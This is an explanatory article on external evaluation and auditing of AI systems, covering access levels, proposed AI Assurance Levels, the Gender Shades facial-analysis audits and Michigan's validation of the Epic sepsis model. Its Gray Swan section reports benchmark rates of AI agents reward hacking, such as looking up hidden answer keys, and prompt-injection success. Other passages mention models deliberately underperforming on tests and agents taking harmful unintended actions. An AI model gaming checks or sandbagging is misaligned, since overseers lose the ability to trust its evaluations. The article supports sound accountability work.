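# External evaluators and auditors of deployed AI systems

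## What external evaluators and auditors do

External evaluators and auditors examine AI systems that they did not build, for people who cannot check the developer's claims themselves. An evaluator or auditor can be a university researcher with an ordinary account, a hospital testing software it has bought, a firm that an employer must hire by law, a government institute, or a nonprofit working inside the company it examines. "Deployed" systems here include those on sale, those a few weeks from release, and those running only on the developer's own premises.

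A company that tests its own AI system chooses the tests, scores the results and decides what to publish. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, objected to this in a keynote, saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). External evaluators have less reason to be lenient, but they usually also know less about the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) describes this as a trade-off in which internal audits invite conflicts of interest and external audits may lack critical data.

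### Evaluation, verification and audit

An evaluation tests or measures what a system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions, for example by asking a model 500 virology questions and counting the right answers. Verification checks whether one particular claim is true, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. An audit checks a system or an organisation against a stated claim, standard or law, and ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on. An audit usually includes some evaluation, but a score of 62% can be judged a pass or a fail only against a required score.

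An audit's value also depends on the standards it uses. In their proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release. An auditor could confirm that claim, but nobody would learn much from the result. They therefore want auditors to apply outside standards as well as the company's own promises.

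Researchers define "audit" differently. Kim and colleagues use it only for checks on outcomes, mostly after release, and use "assurance" for wider inquiries that also cover how the system was designed and built. Brundage and colleagues call both "audits". Readers can therefore learn little from a report's label about how much the evaluators checked.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, internal teams first assess what a model can do and then assess the safeguards, and third parties confirm or supplement that work "where appropriate". Internal audit is a separate function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that reports directly to the board and has, by design, unrestricted access to company information.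 Listed companies and banks have had such units for decades. A company may outsource internal audit to another firm, but the report still goes to the board and the public may never see it. For the public's purposes, an external evaluator is one that is entirely outside the company.

### Where an outsider can stand

What an outsider can find out, and whether anyone else hears of it, depends heavily on how the outsider came to be there.

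| Position | What it can usually see | Who can silence it |
|---|---|---|
| Uninvited tester | The public product and published documents | The developer, by closing accounts or threatening to sue |
| Customer | The product at work on its own patients, staff or applicants | The vendor, if the contract limits publication, or the customer's own management |
| Auditor hired under a legal duty | The data and records that the law covers and the client hands over | The client, unless the law compels publication |
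| Invited tester | Early or special versions, often for a few weeks | The developer, through an approval clause or by ending access |
| Incident investigator | Logs, documents and staff accounts of one failure | The company that holds the records, through the terms of engagement |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, documents and staff, much as an employee would | The developer, by redaction |
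| State institute | Unreleased models and sometimes internal documents | The developer, by declining to take part, or the institute's own government |

Testers who work without a company's invitation have the most freedom to publish but the least protection. AI companies write terms of service to stop misuse, but these terms can also apply to researchers who provoke a model into misbehaving in order to report it. Brundage and colleagues note that researchers fear suspended accounts and legal reprisal, and they propose "safe harbors", which are conditional promises, in law or in company policy, not to punish good-faith testing.

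Evaluators invited by a developer get better access but face more conditions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report from October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute.

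METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is so far the only organization in the highest tier. It is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy in its confidentiality policy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename. Developers may also redact what evaluators publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers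 of such a report therefore have to take the evaluators' word for its conclusions, rather than the developer's.

State institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, but companies take part voluntarily. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, joins nine countries and the European Union and describes its purpose as building shared ways to measure AI. Governments also press for openness. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, proposes that evaluators maximise transparency by default. This is guidance to evaluators, though, and those who have signed a confidentiality agreement cannot follow it without the other party's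 consent. Legislators are now considering a separate dispute over who should choose and pay the evaluator.

### Kinds of access

Testers with access only to the public product, which researchers call black-box access, can type in questions and study the answers. This is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and it is enough for many questions because the public product is what harms or helps the public. However, Brundage and colleagues note that providers may update a model during a test, or quietly substitute a weaker one when their servers are busy, so the tester cannot be sure that all the results describe the same system.

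A developer can also give testers a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has no safeguards and is trained to comply with whatever the user asks. Public models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. Testers need the helpful-only version to learn how much harm could result if the safeguards failed.

Evaluators can have different degrees of access to a model's internals. Grey-box access adds partial information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before answering. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activity inside the network as it runs. Access to internals gives evaluators a better chance of noticing that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test, which its answers alone may not reveal.

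An outsider cannot tell whether a company follows its own rules without access to its records and staff. This includes training data, computing logs, incident reports, minutes of the meeting that approved a release, and interviews with the people who attended. This is the access companies are least willing to give. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps such material from the public because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot easily tell which one applies to a given redaction.

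According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only black-box access at the start of 2026. But since then, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Some tests work better with less access. A tester checking whether a company would notice a criminal splitting a harmful project across several accounts should look like any other customer, because a specially approved account would invalidate the test.

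### From one failure to a claim about risk

Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug. A record of that output, with the exact question, the chatbot's version and the date, proves that the failure can happen. That may be reason enough for the developer to fix it, even though the record doesn't show how often the failure happens.

To estimate an error rate, an evaluator needs a sample, a rule for choosing the cases and an agreed definition of an error. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate. If the chatbot gets 10 of 100 randomly chosen questions wrong, the usual 95% interval for its true error rate runs from about 6% to 17%; with 100 wrong out of 1,000, it narrows to about 8% to 12%. No sample size helps if the questions came from a textbook and the claim is about the questions patients type.

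To establish how a system performs in a particular place, an evaluator needs evidence from that place. A clinic's patients, for example, may be older than the people in the sample, its staff may catch most bad doses or let them through, and the vendor may have added its own filters and instructions to the model. The evaluator has to follow real cases to their outcomes. The findings apply to that clinic, and another clinic needs its own evaluation.

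A claim about a model's capability concerns what the model could do if a skilled person tried hard, such as help a novice make a pathogen. Usage statistics can't settle such a claim, because the behaviour may rarely come up in ordinary use. The evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, skilled people to draw out its best performance, and a way to tell whether it can't do a task or won't. Brundage and colleagues warn that even then, the worst behaviour testers find sets only a lower limit on the worst that is possible, and that tests that find no problems prove less than they appear to.

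A company's overall risk is broader still, because it depends on more than any single model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole by a part, and describe four ways this can happen. An auditor may examine the safer flagship model and miss a riskier internal one. The company may change the settings after the test, for example by adding a tool or loosening a filter. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model refuses a harmful request in one conversation but completes it piece by piece across several. Or the public service may be well guarded while the stored weights are not, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public safeguards. In each case the auditor can be right about what they examined. To judge the company as a whole, they also need an inventory of its systems, evidence about its security,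 and knowledge of who decides what.

Broad findings don't settle narrower questions either. A sound finding that a company's risk of causing a catastrophe is low would not answer the clinic's question about doses.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They do not rate the company's safety, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The scale is for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best.

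AAL-1 (limited assurance) is an audit of one system that takes a few weeks or, at most, a few months. The auditors can query several versions of the model, switch some safeguards on and off, read a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff. They can catch dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policy and paperwork. They accept the company's statements about much else without checking them. The proposal roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000, with "very high uncertainty".

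An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff across departments, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. These checks should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss something a company was determined to hide.

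The upper levels are meant to deal with that company. At AAL-3, the auditors stay for years, have white-box access and may look into anything. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, with the aim of "treaty-grade" confidence, the level rival states would want before trusting each other. An audit at either level could cost several million dollars a year.

The proposal describes AAL-1, the lowest of its four levels, as the peak of current practice. At the time of writing, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, a few weeks at best, and no view of how the company made decisions. The proposal counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its own models among the first audits to reach AAL-1. For that review, METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation.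 Three of the proposal's authors work at METR, so the rating is partly a self-assessment, although the lowest level is not a flattering one. The proposal also acknowledges that some other professions would not call such an engagement an audit.

They expected AAL-2 to become workable by mid-2026 and recommended it as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult, and AAL-4 infeasible for now, because of problems that money alone cannot solve. One is that an auditor who wants to rule out deception must know that nothing is missing, even something as small as one disabled safety feature or a set of weights carried out of a data centre on a USB stick. Methods for proving what a company's chips have and have not been doing are still at the research stage.

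Secrecy is also an obstacle, because the records that would convince a sceptic are often the ones competitors or spies most want. Cryptography may eventually let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such confidential set-up, but so far only on small systems outside production.

A model can change in an afternoon, and an AAL-3 conclusion must lapse when the facts it rests on change, so people or software must monitor the system constantly. One low-tech option is to station auditors inside the company, as American regulators station inspectors at nuclear plants. Anthropic's arrangement with METR resembles this, but NDTV reported that it keeps model architecture off limits, while AAL-3 presumes that auditors may examine everything. The authors guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late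 that year, but only if serious investment began soon.

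## Facial analysis: testing a product without the maker's permission

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis software from three companies through the companies' public services. None of the companies had asked them to. By the time they published, Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, which is part of one of the three companies.

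Buolamwini had found the problem by chance while building an art installation that tracked people's head movements, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019), her written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, she recalled that face-analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She needed a large set of faces to find out how often such failures happened and to whom.

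### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classification software, which labels a photographed face "male" or "female". Using only two labels makes the results easy to score, but they acknowledged that it leaves out transgender people and that the companies did not explain whether the labels meant sex or gender identity.

Existing collections of test photographs were little help. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark intended to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and whose populations were near one end or the other of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist rated each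 face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin-cancer risk, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new collection.

They chose Microsoft and IBM for their large market shares. They chose Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier research suggested that face recognition works better on people from the region where it was developed. None of the three companies reported accuracy on an existing gender benchmark in its documentation. The table gives the share of faces in each group that each product labelled wrongly.

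| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's product was 93.7% accurate on this collection, a figure the company could have truthfully advertised. Of its roughly 80 mistakes, about 56 were on the 271 darker-skinned women, and none were on the about 385 lighter-skinned men.

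A product's overall accuracy also depends on who is in the collection. If the mix of people had matched IJB-A's and each group's error rate had stayed the same, Microsoft's overall accuracy would have been about 98% and IBM's would have risen from 87.9% to about 95%, even though neither product would have been any better at classifying darker-skinned women. Splitting the results only by sex or only by skin tone also hides part of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

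European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits than African ones, which could have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were comparable in quality to the European ones and members' skin types varied most. The pattern held there, with Microsoft's product misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The South African sample had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so a perfect score on them means little, but it had more than 150 darker-skinned women, so their error rate is hard to attribute to luck or blurry pictures.

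The researchers could not establish the cause from outside. They suggested that it might be face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were correlated with skin colour and rare in the training data. To test this, they would have needed the training data, which the companies did not even describe.

### What the companies did next

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the same test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall.

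This time the researchers added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face-analysis company. Amazon's Rekognition mislabelled 8.66% of all faces and 31.37% of darker-skinned women. Kairos's error rates were 6.60% and 22.50%. By the same calculation as before, darker-skinned women accounted for about three quarters of Rekognition's errors. Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition* reports that Rekognition made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

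A commentary on the work in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, accepts that the follow-up does not prove that the audit caused the fixes. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the follow-up cannot show whether they had improved less than the companies shamed by the first audit. They may have been improving at the same speed from a worse start, or not improving at all. The companies in the first audit were also not chosen at random.

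The companies' own statements provide some more direct evidence of an effect. After the audit, Microsoft published an account of how it had changed its training data and testing to get similar results across skin tones and genders, according to the same commentary. IBM described its later dealings with Buolamwini as fruitful and said they had informed a new database of a million faces, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). The audit therefore very probably influenced what these two companies worked on, but it is unknown how much of the improvement would have come anyway.

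The size of the improvement is also less certain than it looks. Buolamwini and Gebru had made their photographs available for download, which let other people check their work but also let companies tune their products to those faces. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reported in its *Note to Press* (2019) that IBM had measured its own error rate at 3.46%, while the researchers had measured it at 16.97%. The higher figure matches the follow-up's result for darker-skinned women. Different photographs, settings or software versions could each produce a gap of that size.

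### Amazon's objection

Amazon responded differently from IBM. Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon's cloud division, called the research misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

His first argument was that the researchers had tested the wrong thing. Facial analysis describes a face (smiling, bearded, male), while facial recognition compares a face with others to identify the person. People were worried about the police using facial recognition. Rekognition used different technology and training data for the two tasks.

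Wood was right about this. A 31% error rate in guessing women's sex doesn't measure how likely the police are to arrest the wrong woman. ITIF criticised newspapers for blurring the same distinction. Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product probably has others, as quoted in WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*. She also pointed out that police can use gender labels to narrow a search. Both points are good reasons to test the recognition product, but they don't show how accurate it is.

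Wood's complaint about confidence thresholds was weaker. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and customers can discard answers that score below a threshold they choose. Amazon recommended 99% for police work, and Wood said the researchers had not disclosed which threshold they had used. But the default was 80%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Amazon had made the same objection the year before, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with police mugshots and got false matches.

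Buolamwini replied that people often keep the default settings and that the software can give a wrong answer a high score, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Amazon had helped police in Washington County, Oregon, build a system that returned the closest matches however low their scores, according to *About-Face*, an article by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO). Gizmodo reported that Amazon did not consider it irresponsible for police to ignore the 99% threshold. If Amazon's own police customers were not using the recommended setting, a test at that setting would not have shown the results they were getting.

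A strict threshold also has a drawback. In the first audit, IBM's software gave its lowest confidence scores to darker-skinned women. Raising the threshold would have removed some errors, but partly by returning no result for more darker-skinned women than people in any other group.

Wood also said that the researchers had used an old version, and that Amazon had greatly improved the software in November 2018, three months after the test. That's a fair caution about the current product, but Buolamwini answered that some customers stay on old versions and asked how many had switched. Wood wrote that Amazon's own tests on more than 12,000 images showed no significant difference in gender classification across six ethnic groups, but he gave no error rates for any group. Amazon also sorted people by ethnicity, which Buolamwini and Gebru had deliberately avoided because skin colour varies so much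 within one ethnic group. For recognition, Amazon reported no false matches against a million faces at the 99% threshold, but Wood did not say how many true matches the software had missed, and a stricter threshold generally means more misses.

Twenty-six researchers signed a public letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. They included Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, and Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

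### Moratoria and later tests

In her testimony of May 2019, Buolamwini asked Congress to halt police adoption of facial recognition until there were rules for it. Companies acted before Congress did. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition's face recognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to US police departments until there was a national law. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021.

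Campaigners had been able to cite the audits' numbers for more than two years by then. But the three companies acted within days of one another at the height of the protests, so the audits can only have been part of the reason. The moratoria had little to do with fixing errors, because Microsoft's and IBM's products were more accurate in 2020 than in 2017 and critics now objected to police having the technology at all. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw gender classification, the feature Buolamwini and Gebru had tested, from its face service, along with age and emotion classification.

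In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published the recognition test that Amazon's critics had lacked. NIST examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though the best had much smaller gaps. NIST did not test Amazon's algorithm. Wood had written that Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside Amazon's cloud, and that Amazon would welcome working with NIST on its tests.

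### What an uninvited tester risks

Amazon answered the audit with a blog post and an offer to collaborate. It could have closed the researchers' accounts instead.

Legal threats are rarer but frightening for someone without a lawyer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Researchers long worried that breaking a website's terms of service would count. In 2020 a federal court in Washington, D.C., rejected that reading in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case brought by academics who wanted to use fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination. The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in *Van Buren v. United States* the next year, and since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. But a company can still sue for breach of contract. The department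 also wrote its policy with security flaws in mind, so it's unclear whether it protects someone who tests a chatbot for racism or bad medical advice.

Safe harbors are meant to close these gaps. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow a published disclosure policy, and not to suspend their accounts for it. The second promise is needed because a suspended account ends the research even if nobody sues. To a developer, though, a researcher trying to extract instructions for a weapon looks just like a criminal trying to do the same. The paper therefore suggests that trusted outside bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a proper appeal afterwards.

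A tester who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. With ordinary software, the finder of a security flaw usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The Gender Shades researchers similarly sent the companies their results before publication. This routine suits AI flaws less well. A tendency to misjudge some people's faces can't be repaired by fixing a single line of code, and a prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on its competitors too. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company reporting programmes that cover more than security, and a shared channel to pass each report to every developer affected.

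Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbors in 2026, which suggests the idea had made limited progress. Protection depends mostly on which company's product a researcher tests. Companies' own disclosures are also patchy. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity firm, reviewed 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. Without those details, an outsider can't check whether a later model still has the problem.

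### Gray Swan's tracker

Outsiders now test AI agents much as Buolamwini and Gebru tested facial analysis software. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, or cheating, in which an agent passes the check on a task without doing the task, for instance by looking up a hidden answer key.

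The agents faced 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

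A gap between under 1% and over 60% is too big to be noise, but 25 scenarios are too few to justify reporting the rates to a decimal place. One cheat in 25 single attempts would be 4%, so a figure of 0.8% must come from repeated runs of the same 25 scenarios.

Another outside test shows how much results depend on the situations chosen. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published CheatBench in autumn 2026. It reported cheating rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In both tests, Grok and Gemini models cheated a lot and Opus 5.5 cheated much less, but most of the other results differed. On CheatBench, Muse Spark 1.3 had the second-lowest rate after Opus 5.5, at 39%, whereas the top seven models in Gray Swan's test were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and six of them had rates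 of 4.1% or lower. A business choosing an agent could use either list to rule some models out, but it would still have to try the rest on its own work, as a hospital must with software it has bought.

The results also differ between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate that iAfrica reported, but two other Google models did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time.

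Gray Swan concludes from its cheating rates that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of larger problems when more is. This is plausible, because training that rewards passing a check can teach a model to game checks in general. But the benchmark measures only the cheating, so the claim about high-stakes behaviour needs separate evidence.

Gray Swan also has business interests at stake. It sells testing and protection for AI systems, so alarming results help promote its products. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model had the lowest cheating rate. The firm says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica. However, it developed 12 new benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, which also makes models. The results show no obvious favouritism towards Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL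 came last on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time.

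## The Epic sepsis model: a hospital tests what it has bought

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, had a commercial program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the organs. Michigan Medicine's researchers tested the program on the hospital's own patients. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis. Prompt treatment improves the chance of survival, but doctors often can't distinguish sepsis from other conditions while it is developing.

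The program came from Epic Systems. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used the company's record-keeping software, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a score from 0 to 100 using data in the patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and earlier illnesses. It is a logistic regression, which gives each of these facts a fixed weight and adds them up. At Michigan it produced a new score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more set off an alert.

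Epic developed the model using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had published a large independent test. Epic kept the model's accuracy figures on a website for customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

### What Michigan found

Wong, Otles and colleagues reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019 for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used clinical records to identify which patients had developed sepsis and when, and counted only the model's scores from before that point. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

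Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

At the alert threshold of 6, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases. This share is its sensitivity, which is a different measure from the AUC of 0.63. The model's specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert, was 83%. The most useful number for a nurse answering an alert is the predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be right, which was 12%.

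Predictive value depends on both the model and how common sepsis is. The table applies the model's sensitivity and specificity, as measured at Michigan, to 1,000 hospitalisations at Michigan's sepsis rate and at a lower rate of 2%.

| Per 1,000 hospitalisations | Sepsis rate of 7% | Sepsis rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| Cases flagged | 23 | 7 |
| Cases missed | 47 | 13 |
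| False alarms | 158 | 167 |
| Alerts that are right | about 1 in 8 | about 1 in 25 |

The model is equally good at telling patients with sepsis from those without it in both columns. But at the lower sepsis rate, there are fewer cases to find and slightly more false alarms.

This arithmetic explains much of the gap between Michigan's result and an earlier, more favourable one. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) studied 8,206 hospitalisations at five Colorado hospitals and found that 44% of alerts were correct. One author worked at Epic. But 18% of these hospitalisations counted as sepsis, compared with 7% at Michigan. At Michigan's rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 20% of the alerts would have been correct.

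The Michigan researchers also checked how often staff could have learned something new from an alert. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find each such patient.

### Why the hospital didn't need Epic's consent

Michigan Medicine could run the test alone because its records contained both the model's scores and what happened to the patients afterwards. Buolamwini and Gebru had to assemble their own test cases, whereas a hospital accumulates them by treating people. The Michigan researchers could measure the model's accuracy from the scores and outcomes, so they didn't need its weights or training data.

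They did need time and statistical skill. In an editorial published alongside the study, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, and Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to support data scientists who can evaluate such models, Fierce Healthcare reported. The published tests come mostly from large systems with ties to universities, which are most likely to have such people. A small rural hospital has the same right to examine its own records but may have nobody to do it.

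### Epic's objections

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had trained the model on billing codes, so a patient counted as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it. Epic's definition dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who co-led the Michigan study, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition, according to University of Michigan IHPI. He objected that hospitals bill inconsistently, and that a model trained this way learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already recognised.

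In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this by calculating the AUC for 77,582 hospitalisations in several ways. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge. It was 0.62, almost the same as in the first study, when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also left out scores from after staff had ordered a sepsis test or treatment.

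The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score and trigger a warning about a condition the doctor was already treating. Some of the fall to 0.47 may instead have occurred because early scores rest on fewer test results. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, staff ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis, so a warning usually had to come early to be useful. In Colorado, the score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood to measure lactate, a common step when they suspect sepsis.

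Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also said the researchers had picked a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration". Epic argued that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. But according to Kamran and colleagues, the hospital's operations committee had in fact chosen the threshold of 6 for its alerts, and Epic itself recommended a setting between 5 and 8.

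A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model was already missing 67% of cases and would have missed more. According to TechTarget, a study of five hospitals found that thresholds of 8 to 10 made the model more specific, but it missed more cases and warned later than two older scoring methods. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because AUC summarises performance across all thresholds.

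Epic was right to advise each hospital to tune the model before using it, but the original version allowed little tuning. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe its weights as static in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A hospital could adjust the threshold, but that didn't change how the model ranked patients.

Epic's best argument concerned the 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed. Finding them would be a benefit if staff kept answering the alerts. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Even a mediocre predictor might save lives by making staff look harder for sepsis. However, as Dutta and colleagues warn about a similar before-and-after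 study, staff who look harder also find milder cases. Those patients are less likely to die, so the death rate can fall even if the software helps no patients.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own past patients, and it uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with organ damage. These changes address two of the Michigan criticisms. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports Epic's explanation that Sepsis-3 didn't exist when it developed the first model and that doctors had since recommended it. The Michigan study probably influenced the redesign, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

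Many hospitals kept the old version. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested that version on 2023 data from two county emergency departments in Houston. It caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window.

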